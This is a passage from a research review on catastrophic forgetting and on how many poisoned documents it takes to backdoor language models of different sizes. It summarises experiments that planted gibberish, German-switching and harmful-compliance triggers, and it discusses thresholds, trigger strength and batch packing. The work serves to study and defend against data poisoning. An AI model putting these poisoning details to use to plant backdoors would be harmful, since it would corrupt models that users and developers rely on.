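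Two years later, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that wider networks forgot less. They trained networks on handwritten digits rotated by five angles, one angle after another. Widening a two-layer network from 32 to 2,048 units cut average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. When they trained networks on 20 successive groups of photographs, multiplying the width by eight cut forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points. Adding layers did not reduce forgetting and sometimes increased it.

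Increasing the width 64-fold removed only a little more than a quarter of the forgetting on digits, about as much as replaying a small store of old examples did in a narrow network. The wider networks also learned each new task slightly better, so learning less doesn't explain why they forgot less.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular in wider networks, a result similar to the later OLMo measurements. They argued that capacity alone can't explain forgetting, and gave the example of two linear models, one with a single layer and one with two, that can represent exactly the same functions. For a suitable pair of tasks, the single-layer model forgets nothing but the two-layer model can forget, because gradient descent changes them in different ways.

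In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found that the benefit of size depended on pretraining. They pretrained image models on about 14 million pictures, then trained them on two smaller tasks in turn. After the second task, a model with 5.7 million parameters had lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first, while one with 86.7 million had lost less than half a percent.

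Models that started from random parameters showed no clear benefit from size. Pretrained models forgot less even when the researchers stopped training them early so that both kinds did equally well on the first task, so higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. Pretrained models also represented different classes in more nearly perpendicular directions, and this effect increased with size. Some of these models differed mainly in depth, so the result isn't specifically about width. The researchers saw similar trends in a preliminary test on language models.

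Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, suggested that training length had confounded the result from Mirzadeh and colleagues, who trained on each task for only five passes through the data. When Wenger and colleagues trained deep image classifiers briefly, wider ones forgot less, but this advantage disappeared when they trained the networks to high accuracy on every task. They concluded that much of the apparent benefit in their short runs came from incomplete learning, since a network that hasn't fully learned a task has less to forget. This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, in which the wider networks learned more and still forgot less.

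In shallow networks, by contrast, Wenger and colleagues found that forgetting fell steadily as width increased. The parameters of those networks also barely moved from their starting values, which suggested a possible way to reconcile the contrasting results.

A very wide network can fit a task by changing each parameter by a tiny amount, so its internal features barely change. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the features change substantially. Whether training is lazy or rich depends partly on how the designer scales the network's outputs and learning rate as width increases.

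Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trained image classifiers under both kinds of scaling. Wider networks forgot less when the added width made training lazier, meaning that their features changed less. When the scaling was adjusted so that wide networks changed their features as much as narrow ones did, width made almost no difference. They also varied the amount of feature change directly, from 0 (fully lazy) to 1 (fully rich). Final accuracy was highest at about 0.1. Above that level, forgetting rose sharply and extra width did not help.

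Long training and reasonably high learning rates make training richer, which explains why the benefit disappeared in Wenger and colleagues' longer runs. But lazy training can't be the whole reason large OLMo models did better on rare tasks, because those models clearly formed new features for those tasks.

Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, found both in theory and in experiments that each further increase in width reduces forgetting by less. Their analysis covers only simple feed-forward networks and relies on an unproved assumption about how far the parameters move during training.

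Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, derived an upper bound on forgetting for a network with one hidden layer. One term of the bound is proportional to

η²T²K² / √m

where T is the number of updates per task, K the number of later tasks and m the width. Doubling the length of training multiplies this term by four, so the network must be 16 times as wide to bring it back down. The other terms grow with training too, and width doesn't reduce them at all. An upper bound doesn't show how much a network will actually forget, but this one agrees with the experiments in which longer training cancelled the benefit of width.

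Under the interference theory, a network is protected only from updates for tasks it already performs well. In continual learning, the network hasn't yet learned the second task when it starts training on it, so it lacks this protection at first. During most of pretraining, by contrast, a model sees familiar kinds of text, and the rare task keeps coming back.

The null results for image classifiers are therefore weak evidence against the theory's account of pretraining. They are better evidence about fine-tuning, where a model trains on new data and may never see the old data again, and they give little reason to expect width alone to preserve what the model learned before.

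### Memorised text and injected facts

Studies of memorisation in language models are closer to the pretraining case. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) found in *Memorization Without Overfitting* that larger models memorise more of their training text before overfitting and tend to forget less of it as training continues.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages with made-up facts into the training text and measured how the probability of each fact changed. This probability rose after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text, roughly as a power law in the number of updates. Huang and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that larger models retain injected text for longer.

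In the one-neuron model from the previous section, forgetting is exponential, so almost nothing survives a long gap between exposures to a rare example. Under a power law, forgetting is fast at first and then ever slower, so a faint trace can last much longer. If real models forget this way, widely spaced exposures could still add up, even in networks that forget most of what they learn from each one.

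Huang and colleagues think models learn general rules from such traces. A single comparison example gives almost no information about the hidden order of 100 tokens, so a model has to keep something from each example until it has seen enough to work out the order. On this view, memorisation is a step towards generalisation for rare tasks.

### Spare capacity

A larger model trained on the same text usually has more spare capacity, so the effects of size and spare capacity are easy to confuse. Marek and colleagues separated them by varying both model size and training length. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters could hold 12 to 24 million bits, or at most 3 megabytes, however much text it trains on.

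They trained one model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000 per parameter (about 100 billion tokens in total), then fine-tuned both on Spanish. To limit forgetting, they generated text from each model before fine-tuning and penalised any later change in its predictions on that text.

The briefly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. With a weak penalty, the heavily trained model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. Strengthening the penalty reduced the forgetting, but the model then didn't reach the target even after 100 passes through the data.

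When Marek and colleagues trained models of different sizes until they predicted ordinary text equally well, the larger ones forgot less during fine-tuning, with or without the penalty. The penalty reduced forgetting by much more than size did. However, a larger model needs less text to reach a given loss, so the larger models were also trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters. They also estimated how full a model was from its size and its loss on ordinary text, rather than measuring stored information directly.

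In 2022, Ramasesh and colleagues found the opposite effect of training length in image models. The models forgot less the longer they were pretrained, and the researchers found no case in which more pretraining made forgetting worse. Both results could be right if pretraining first builds features that later tasks can share, and only much later uses up the remaining capacity. The image models may never have reached that second stage, but nobody has shown this.

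The capacity explanation is largely compatible with the interference theory, since spare capacity protects a rare feature in both. They differ on the effect of longer training. In the interference theory, the common tasks have a fixed set of features, so a wide network's spare capacity stays free however long it trains. But real text always contains more to learn, so further training can keep filling that capacity with minor patterns that are still more useful than the rare feature.

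This complicates the OLMo comparison. The 20M model was much narrower than the 1B model, but it was also much closer to its capacity, because in a full run it trained on 7,300 tokens per parameter and the 1B model on 164. Comparing the models at equal loss or equal compute doesn't remove the problem, because the smaller model has still seen more text for its size. A cleaner test would compare models of the same width trained for different lengths of time, and models of different widths trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

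Compute-optimal training keeps the number of training tokens per parameter constant, so it fills about the same fraction of a large model's capacity as of a small one's. If forgetting depends on that fraction, it shouldn't change much with size in compute-optimal models. But a rare pattern presumably takes up about the same amount of capacity in any model, and a model ten times as large has ten times as much left over. If forgetting depends instead on the absolute amount of unused capacity, larger models should still retain more. The experiments by Marek and colleagues don't distinguish between these possibilities.

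## What the theory predicts for a poisoned example

Huang and colleagues tested their theory on harmless number puzzles, not on poisoned data. Like those puzzles, a backdoor is rare, and a model can learn it only from the inserted examples because ordinary text gives no information about it. If we treat a backdoor as another rare task, the theory predicts how the poisoning threshold changes with width.

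### A backdoor as a rare task

In the theory, a network keeps a feature only if its utility (frequency times strength) is higher than that of the weakest common feature it would displace. Poisoned examples, such as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted, have a very low frequency, so a backdoor must be very strong to be kept.

Strength is how much the loss on the poisoned text falls once the network has learned the backdoor. It can be large, because the text after a trigger is usually text the model would otherwise consider very unlikely. Suppose a model gives a one in 10,000 chance that an English document will switch to German at a given point. The first German token then has a loss of ln(10,000), or about 9.2, which is several times a well-trained model's average. Learning the backdoor removes most of that loss, but it lowers the loss on later tokens much less, because the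 preceding German makes more German likely with or without a trigger. The poisoned examples for the German backdoor each contained 300 translated tokens, but probably only the first few taught the model much about the trigger.

A high loss adds to utility only if learning can remove it. In the gibberish attack, the tokens after the trigger were chosen at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so even a model with a perfect backdoor has a loss of about ln(200,000), or 12.2, on each of them. The backdoor's strength is only the loss above 12.2 that a model has when it predicts normal text after the trigger.

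Simplicity also helps the attacker, because whether the network learns a feature depends on that feature's own utility. If a task makes up 1% of the data and has a total strength of 2, a single feature with all of that strength has a utility of 0.02. If 20 features share the strength equally, each has a utility of 0.001. A fixed phrase that triggers something the model can already do, such as writing German, should need few new features. A trigger that depends on the meaning of a whole passage should need more, and therefore a wider network or more examples.

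The theory also assumes that tasks are perpendicular, which is more plausible for an odd trigger than for most natural tasks. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so clean updates should change the features that detect it very little. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) supports this in a much simpler setting. It proves that the most effective trigger for a linear classifier with a squared loss lies along the direction in which the clean data vary least, because the clean data constrain the classifier least there. It also reports the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

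Common updates can still affect the other half of the backdoor, the planted behaviour, because the model produces German after a trigger using the same mechanisms it uses to produce German anywhere else.

### Misaligned text without a trigger

The theory fits diffuse misaligned data much less well, because these data pair a different response with inputs that the common data already cover. Suppose a corpus contains 250 harmful answers to some kind of request and 250,000 good ones, and nothing in a request indicates which kind of answer follows. The loss is lowest when the model gives a harmful answer a probability of 250/250,250, or about 0.1%. Doubling the number of good answers roughly halves that probability. If all 250 harmful answers instead follow a trigger that never appears in the clean text, the loss is lowest when the probability of a harmful answer after the trigger is 100%, however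 much clean text there is.

This argument doesn't depend on width. It suggests that the number of poisoned examples could matter most for a backdoor, while their share of the training set could matter most for diffuse data.

Interference leads to the same conclusion. Updates from common tasks fade only when the model already predicts those tasks well. If harmful examples make the model more likely to give harmful answers to ordinary requests, its loss on good answers rises, and the next good examples push it back toward them. Extra neurons can't separate good and harmful answers if the inputs are identical.

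In practice the inputs are rarely identical. Harmful text often has its own vocabulary, format or source, and a model could use those cues as a natural trigger. A larger model may be better at finding them, so it could retain the harmful pattern in its original context and show little of it elsewhere. Some diffuse data may therefore behave partly like a backdoor.

### Gradients measured on poisoned data

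A few studies comparing the gradients of clean and poisoned examples suggest that backdoors are less separate from common tasks than perpendicular gradients would imply. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) examines a robot-control model fine-tuned on data with 1% poison. When clean and triggered examples updated the same small set of added weights, their gradients conflicted 68% of the time. Their average cosine similarity was −0.103, so they also conflicted on average, whereas the average in the small OLMo model was slightly positive.

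The same study also reduced the conflict by using separate added weights for the clean and triggered examples. The attack's success rose from 68.8% to 74.6%, while performance on clean tasks hardly changed. This is direct evidence that interference from clean data can weaken a backdoor, although the gain is modest and the poison rate was hundreds of times higher than in the pretraining experiments.

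Older work measured the size of the gradients, the quantity in Huang and colleagues' theorem. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that poisoned examples gave classifiers larger gradients than clean ones, and that the two pointed in opposing directions. The difference in size grew when the researchers introduced the poison to a model that had already learned the clean data, because the clean gradients had shrunk by then, an effect the theory relies on.

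*BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of standard backdoor attacks and defences, likewise found much larger gradients on poisoned examples. Models usually learned those examples faster than clean ones, and at least one defence uses this difference to detect poisoned examples. Exceptions included some runs of BadNets, one of the earliest backdoor attacks.

No published study appears to have measured how this conflict between clean and poisoned updates changes with model size. The evidence shows that the two can interfere, but not that they interfere less in larger models.

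### How the threshold should change with width

The theory can still give a prediction if we add some assumptions about scale. The illustrative calculation below extends the condition in Huang and colleagues' paper but does not appear there.

A rare feature holds its place if its utility is above μ_N, the utility of the weakest common feature in a network of width N. Suppose that μ_N falls as a power of width, in proportion to N^(−s). A large s means that common features quickly become less useful as the network works down the list. Suppose also that depth is fixed, so that the parameter count grows as N², and that the training data grow in proportion to the parameters. A fixed number n of poisoned examples then has a share of the data proportional to n/N². If the backdoor's strength is the same at every size, it holds its place when

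n/N² > constant × N^(−s)

and the threshold count n* is therefore proportional to N^(2−s).

The 2 in this exponent comes from dilution by the growing dataset, and the s comes from the weaker competition in a wider network, which has the opposite effect. The threshold rises with size when s is below 2, because dilution is the stronger effect, stays constant when s = 2, and falls when s is above 2.

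From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the width grows about 4.7-fold at fixed depth. If the threshold is 250 documents for the smallest model, the predicted thresholds are:

| Model size | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 460 | 250 | 140 |
| 7 billion | 850 | 250 | 73 |
| 13 billion | 1,160 | 250 | 54 |

Forgetting between exposures gives the same exponent. In the one-neuron example, where the common feature had a utility of about 1, each common update multiplied the rare alignment by 1 − 2η. For a direction whose common feature has utility μ_N, the factor is 1 − 2ημ_N, so about e^(−2ημ_N G) of the alignment is left after a gap of G updates. At a fixed batch size, the gap is proportional to N²/n. At a fixed learning rate, the fraction left after each gap therefore stays the same across sizes if n grows as N^(2−s).

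Scaling laws give a rough value for s. The loss remaining in a network of width N is the total utility of the features it doesn't keep, which falls as N^(1−s). Huang and colleagues cite an exponent of 0.46 for the fall in loss with parameter count when data are unlimited. At fixed depth, parameter count grows as N², so the loss falls as N^(−0.92). Equating the two exponents gives s ≈ 1.9, and the threshold then rises only from 250 to about 280. With 0.34, the exponent they give for compute-optimal training, s is about 1.7 and the threshold rises to about 410.

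Both values are compatible with the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which 100 documents failed and 250 worked at every model size. The threshold therefore can't have changed by more than a factor of 2.5 in either direction, which puts s between about 1.4 and 2.6.

This agreement depends heavily on how one counts capacity. If a network can hold many more features than it has neurons, the number of features it keeps might grow with the parameter count instead of the width. With the exponent of 0.46, the same reasoning then predicts that the threshold falls from 250 documents to about 60, which contradicts the finding that 100 were not enough in the largest model. The agreement also depends on depth. If depth grows in proportion to width, the data grow as N³ and the threshold is constant at s = 3, not s = 2.

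### Where the mapping may fail

The utility condition describes where training would settle if it went on long enough. But compute-optimal training stops while the loss is still falling, and a model typically trains on each planted document only once. The model may therefore see a backdoor above the threshold too few times to learn it, and may still have a backdoor below the threshold when training stops.

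A model might also need a minimum number of exposures even if it forgot nothing between them. If that minimum is about the same at every model size and interference is weak, the threshold will be constant whatever the value of s. A constant threshold is therefore poor evidence for the interference theory, which predicts one only when two effects happen to cancel.

Forgetting may also be slower than the one-neuron example suggests. Souly and colleagues trained a nearly finished 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on five poisoned batches and then on clean text for about 1,000 updates. Attack success fell roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of the number of updates lowered it by about the same amount. This result isn't strictly comparable with the example's exponential decay, because attack success needn't be proportional to alignment and the learning rate was at its lowest. But if the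 logarithmic pattern is general, the longer gaps in large training runs weaken the attack less than the formula implies.

A trigger also differs from the regression tasks in the mixture model. In that model the task is known, but a language model has to learn to recognise the trigger, which is most of what it must learn. The condition that links the trigger to the behaviour is also nonlinear.

Nobody has measured s for the features that compete with a backdoor. The value from scaling laws is an average over everything in ordinary text, but the trigger may compete with only a small part of it. The backdoor's strength may also change with model size. If a larger model gives even lower probabilities to gibberish in the middle of normal prose, learning the backdoor removes more loss, which would lower the threshold.

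### Sample efficiency and spare capacity

Larger models could offset dilution by being more sample-efficient, even if models of every size forgot at the same rate. Researchers could separate this explanation from better retention by giving models of several sizes the same poisoned examples in consecutive updates, then repeating the experiment with more and more clean text between them. If larger models learn the poisoned examples better even in consecutive updates, they are more sample-efficient. If their advantage appears only as the amount of clean text grows, they are better at retention.

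One existing experiment covers part of this. Souly and colleagues took versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 pretraining batches, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. With the same learning rate, all three reached high attack success after about four batches, so the amount of clean text already seen made no visible difference to how fast the model learned the backdoor. However, the experiment used only one model size and no clean text between the poisoned batches, so it can't show whether larger models retain more.

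Another explanation is that larger models have more room to memorise. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define a classifier family's memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of extra sets of inputs it can memorise without spoiling its answers on the real data. Real data must almost never fall in these sets, which might contain, for example, images with an attacker's sticker in the corner. They proved that a backdoor attack can exist exactly when this capacity is above zero. A capacity of k lets an attacker plant k different backdoors at once.

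These theorems concern what a classifier could represent. They don't give the number of examples that training needs, so they can't by themselves explain a constant threshold. They do suggest testing whether capacity is the limit by planting more and more unrelated backdoors in models of different sizes. If it is, the maximum number of backdoors a model can hold should grow with its size, and models that have trained for longer should hold fewer. The gaps between exposures should also make little difference once a model has had enough exposures.

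The Pythia result is mild evidence that the model was not short of capacity, since the latest checkpoint learned the backdoor as quickly as the earliest. But the full training run used only about 43 tokens per parameter, far below the 17,000 at which Marek and colleagues saw new learning displace old, so a model closer to its capacity limit might behave differently.

### Feature learning

A third theory depends on whether the network changes its internal features during training. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a classifier that has to separate two clouds of points and is small enough to solve exactly. An attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one cloud, shifts them by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other cloud's label. The shift is the trigger and α is its strength.

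A classifier without feature learning can only draw a straight boundary. The poison tilts that boundary by an amount proportional to π × α, where π is the fraction of training data that is poisoned and α is the trigger strength. The trigger also shifts a test point by α, so the total push towards the wrong label is proportional to π × α². To keep that push constant as poison gets rarer, the attacker must increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

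With feature learning, the classifier also has a neuron that squares its input, and training can align that neuron with the trigger. The poison gives this neuron a weight proportional to π × α², and the neuron's response to a triggered point grows as α². The push is therefore proportional to π × α⁴, so the required trigger strength grows only as π^(−1/4). If the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger without feature learning but only 10 times stronger with it.

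Seddik and Seddik checked these exponents on synthetic points and on simulated data matched to the statistics of three image collections. With 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded on the simulated digits 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. A weaker trigger was also enough in ordinary neural networks when their features could change. The main tests used poisoned fractions from 1% to 36%, so applying the result to the 0.00016% in Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run is a very long extrapolation.

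They present their theory as a mechanism for the constant count that Souly and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain that result by itself. In both formulas, a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed fraction of poisoned examples, so the count must still grow with the dataset. Feature learning lowers that fraction but doesn't make it shrink as the dataset grows. For a fixed count to work across the roughly 22-fold increase in data from the smallest model to the largest, the trigger would have to become about 2.2 times stronger, or 4.7 times stronger without feature learning, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size. The theory could still fit their result if larger models represent the same phrase more distinctly, but nobody has shown that they do.

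The theory also implies that some very wide networks could be harder to backdoor. According to *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024), training becomes lazy in the limit of infinite width unless the designer scales the network's weights and learning rates in a particular way, known as μP. Lazy training keeps the features close to their random starting values. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with any given trigger, and the smaller the overlap, the less weight the poison gives to the squaring neuron. A neuron with a frozen random feature therefore hardly detects the trigger, leaving only the weaker effect of the tilted boundary.

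This result covers only one neuron, and a wide network has many random features that it could combine into a detector. The result is also unlikely to describe large language models, which clearly form new features. But it suggests that the conditions that make a backdoor harder to learn may also make it harder to forget. Graldi and colleagues found that extra width reduced forgetting only when features changed little, which is also when a backdoor should be hardest to plant. Researchers could test this by fixing the width and the number of poisoned examples, varying only how much the features change, and measuring attack success immediately after the poisoning and again after extended clean training.

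Trigger strength has a further complication. Flynn and colleagues varied the strength of the trigger in the training data while keeping the one used at test time fixed. Attack success first rose with the training strength and then fell. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight on the trigger is enough. The loss on those examples then almost vanishes, and so does the gradient that would have increased the weight. When the classifier later meets the weaker test trigger, that small weight has little effect. For the squared loss, the weight is approximately

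A × α / (B + C × α²)

where A, B and C are positive numbers that don't depend on α. It peaks at α² = B/C. The researchers saw the same rise and fall in ResNet-18 with 5% poison.

This doesn't contradict Seddik and Seddik, who used the same trigger strength in training and testing. The two papers' results also agree on the best direction for a trigger. Seddik and Seddik write that triggers are more effective along directions in which the data vary a lot, but their formula divides by that variance, which implies that triggers work better along directions with little variation, as Flynn and colleagues found. For language models, the backfiring result suggests that a conspicuous trigger in the training data could produce a backdoor that responds poorly to a fainter version, though neither group tested this.

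### Contrast with clean data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can help the attacker, whereas all the explanations so far treat it as neutral at best. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users by a model without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

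More training doesn't explain the result, because the same number of updates on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so nothing in those lists links German to the name in particular. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the only cue for German. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that passes to the copy is

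L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to about 0.76. Unrelated clean data, with q = 0, leave it at 0.03, and in the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions did reduce the German answers to zero.

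Contrast could therefore cancel some of the effect of dilution, even if model size played no role. But contrast probably isn't the main reason for the constant count in pretraining. Clarke and colleagues found that extra clean data began to weaken the backdoor again once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average, and planted web documents are much rarer than that. They also studied only fine-tuning, mostly in two small language models.

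Contrast and interference make opposite predictions about clean text that resembles the poison. Under interference, this text should damage a backdoor most, because it uses the same features for different answers, whereas under contrast it should help the backdoor most. An experiment could settle this by varying only how closely the clean text resembles the poison and keeping the model, the number of poisoned examples and the total amount of data fixed.

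## How many poisoned examples a larger model needs

Under the interference theory, the poisoning threshold could rise, fall or stay level as models grow, depending on how quickly competition from common features weakens. The best empirical evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch on poisoned text.

### Seventy-two pretraining runs

The researchers trained models at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on a compute-optimal amount of text with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. For the two smallest sizes, they also used half and double that amount of text. They trained three models with different random seeds for each of the 24 combinations.

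Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and the gibberish. The researchers tested every model on 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger.

The backdoor worked in every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents and in none trained with 100. In Anthropic's published charts, 500 documents raised perplexity after the trigger by about 355 to 460 at every model size, far above the 50 that counted as success. With 250 documents, the final increase was mostly between 400 and 520 for the three larger sizes, but only about 240 for the smallest.

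The researchers tested the models throughout training, so the charts also show roughly how many poisoned documents each model had processed when the backdoor appeared. The table lists those counts alongside the average distance between poisoned documents in a run with 250 of them.

| Model | Training tokens | Average gap between poisoned documents | Documents processed when the backdoor appeared |
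|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, half data | 6 billion | 24 million tokens | 150–250 |
| 600M | 12 billion | 48 million | 150–250 |
| 600M, double data | 24 billion | 96 million | 150–250 |
| 2B, half data | 20 billion | 80 million | 100–200 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 160 million | 100–200 |
| 2B, double data | 80 billion | 320 million | 100–200 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 560 million | 100–125 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 1.04 billion | 100–125 |

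The 7B and 13B models began to respond to the trigger after slightly more than 100 documents, so their runs with 100 documents may have failed because they ended just too early. The threshold could be a little over 100 documents for the largest models and closer to 200 for the smallest, a modest fall with size. But the order in which models responded doesn't consistently follow size. In the runs with 250 documents, the 2B model responded first, about 45% of the way through training.

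### Whether size makes up for dilution

Greater size may have made up for the longer gaps between poisoned documents in the larger models, or neither size nor gaps may matter much for this attack. The runs with half and double the data help separate these explanations because they change the gap while model size stays fixed. In the 600M model, the backdoor appeared after 150 to 250 poisoned documents in both runs. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, the run with double the data would have needed four times as many poisoned documents as the run with half.

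Comparing the 250-document and 500-document runs widens the range of gaps between poisoned documents. In the 600M model, the average gap varies from 12 million tokens (500 documents in half the data) to 96 million (250 documents in double the data). Over that eightfold range, the backdoor still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents. The curves for 250 and 500 documents lined up less closely in the smallest models than in the largest. This could mean that small models are more sensitive to spacing, but with three seeds per combination, it could also be noise.

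The results put rough limits on both effects if, as before, the threshold grows with corpus size as D^a and shrinks with model size as 1/N^b. In the 600M model, the threshold stayed between 100 and 250 poisoned examples while the data grew fourfold, so 4^a can't exceed 2.5 and a can't exceed about 0.66. If the threshold were a fixed percentage of the data, a would be 1. Across the four main sizes, data and parameters both grew about 22-fold and the threshold again stayed between 100 and 250, so a and b can't differ by more than about 0.3.

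Some cancellation is therefore still possible. If a and b were both 0.3, dilution alone would multiply the threshold by 2.5 between the smallest and largest models, and the increase in model size would cancel that rise. In the 600M model, the same exponent would raise the threshold by only 50% between the smallest and largest datasets, and the scatter in the charts could hide an increase that small.

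Two of the training runs also happen to compare model sizes on nearly the same amount of data. The 600M model with double data trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2B model with half data trained on 20 billion. The backdoor appeared after 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smaller model and 100 to 200 in the larger. If the difference is real, larger models are slightly easier to backdoor, but the two ranges overlap and the smaller model had trained on four times as many tokens per parameter.

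This neither confirms nor refutes the interference theory. If a 600M model already loses so little between exposures that an eightfold change in the gap barely matters, extra width can prevent little further loss. The smallest language models that Huang and colleagues trained had 7 and 29 million parameters, far fewer than any model here. Repeating the poisoning experiment at those sizes would be a better test, because the threshold might depend on the gap in models that small.

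At the other end of the scale, Anthropic notes that nobody knows whether the pattern continues beyond 13 billion parameters.

### Poisoned examples and gradient steps

In a set of experiments that used less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point to plant the German backdoor. They varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often those batches occurred (every batch, every second batch or every fifth).

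For a given share of poisoned sequences, the model needed the same number of them whether they came in every batch or in every fifth. In related runs with overall poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, attack success again depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had processed.

This is weaker evidence against dilution than the pretraining runs, because only four clean batches separate exposures. In pretraining, 23 to 500 clean batches separate poisoned documents, if batches there are the size of Pythia's.

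The model did need more poisoned sequences when they made up a larger share of each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned text, and dense packing spreads the same number of poisoned sequences over fewer steps. This is plausible because training averages the gradients from all the examples in a batch before changing the parameters. Hundreds of similar examples in one batch are therefore largely redundant, whereas an example in the next batch can build on what the model has just learned.

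But the number of steps can't be the only thing that matters. When the researchers used batches made up entirely of poison, the model learned the German backdoor in about four steps, which contained 4,096 poisoned sequences. Four steps with one poisoned sequence each are unlikely to have worked as well, since 100 separate documents weren't enough to teach the gibberish backdoor. Putting more poison in a batch evidently helps the model learn a backdoor, but with diminishing returns.

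In realistic pretraining, the number of poisoned documents is almost the same as the number of training steps that include poison. With batches of two million tokens, the 600M model takes about 5,700 steps, so nearly all of its 250 poisoned documents fall in different batches. In the larger models, poisoned documents are even less likely to share a batch. So if a model needs a fixed number of steps that include poison, it also needs a fixed number of poisoned documents.

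### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

Researchers can test a wider range of dilution with fine-tuning, because each run is short and cheap. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, attack success still depended largely on the number of poisoned examples.

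The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also taught it the backdoor that makes it switch to German. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack success rate for the German backdoor passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The harmful backdoor needed more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5 than in Llama. The researchers couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

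To summarise the trends, they used a program that searches for simple formulas matching the data. For Llama it found

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where S is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Taking logarithms twice gives the number needed for a chosen success rate:

β = [ln ln n − ln ln(0.86/S)] / 0.151

The formula depends on dataset size only through ln ln n, which grows extremely slowly. For 80% success, it gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, 32 in 10,000 and 34 in 100,000. Squaring the size of the dataset adds fewer than five. If the attack instead required a fixed percentage of the dataset, the attacker would need 100 times as many poisoned examples in the largest dataset as in the smallest.

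The formula for GPT-3.5 has a similar shape:

S = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

However, the formula underestimates the number of examples needed for 80% success, giving 32 to 37 when the experiments needed 50 to 90. Rounding could explain much of this gap, since replacing 0.9 with 0.94 gives 54 to 63.

The Pythia formula doesn't contain the dataset size at all:

S = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

It reaches 90% at β = 4, which fits the experiments only if β counts fully poisoned batches and not single examples.

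Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well and that small changes to the data can produce a different formula. The double logarithm is therefore much more reliable as a description of the range they tested than as a prediction of what happens with a billion examples.

The choice of clean data matters too. In the Llama experiments, the clean data included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. These examples are the most likely to compete with the backdoor because they pair the same kind of request with the opposite answer. But the researchers always used equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples, and increased only the harmless instructions 100-fold. The experiments show that unrelated data hardly dilute a backdoor, but they leave open whether a large number of extra refusals would.

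*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a similar pattern with a different attack. Its poisoned examples paired a harmful request and a trigger word with the single-word reply "Sure", and the training data contained no harmful answers. With more than about 50 such examples in the data, the fine-tuned models almost always replied "Sure" to triggered requests, and the Llama models often went on to answer them. The threshold was similar for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. These experiments have the same limitation, though, because they also matched each poisoned example with a refusal.

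### Learning rate and order

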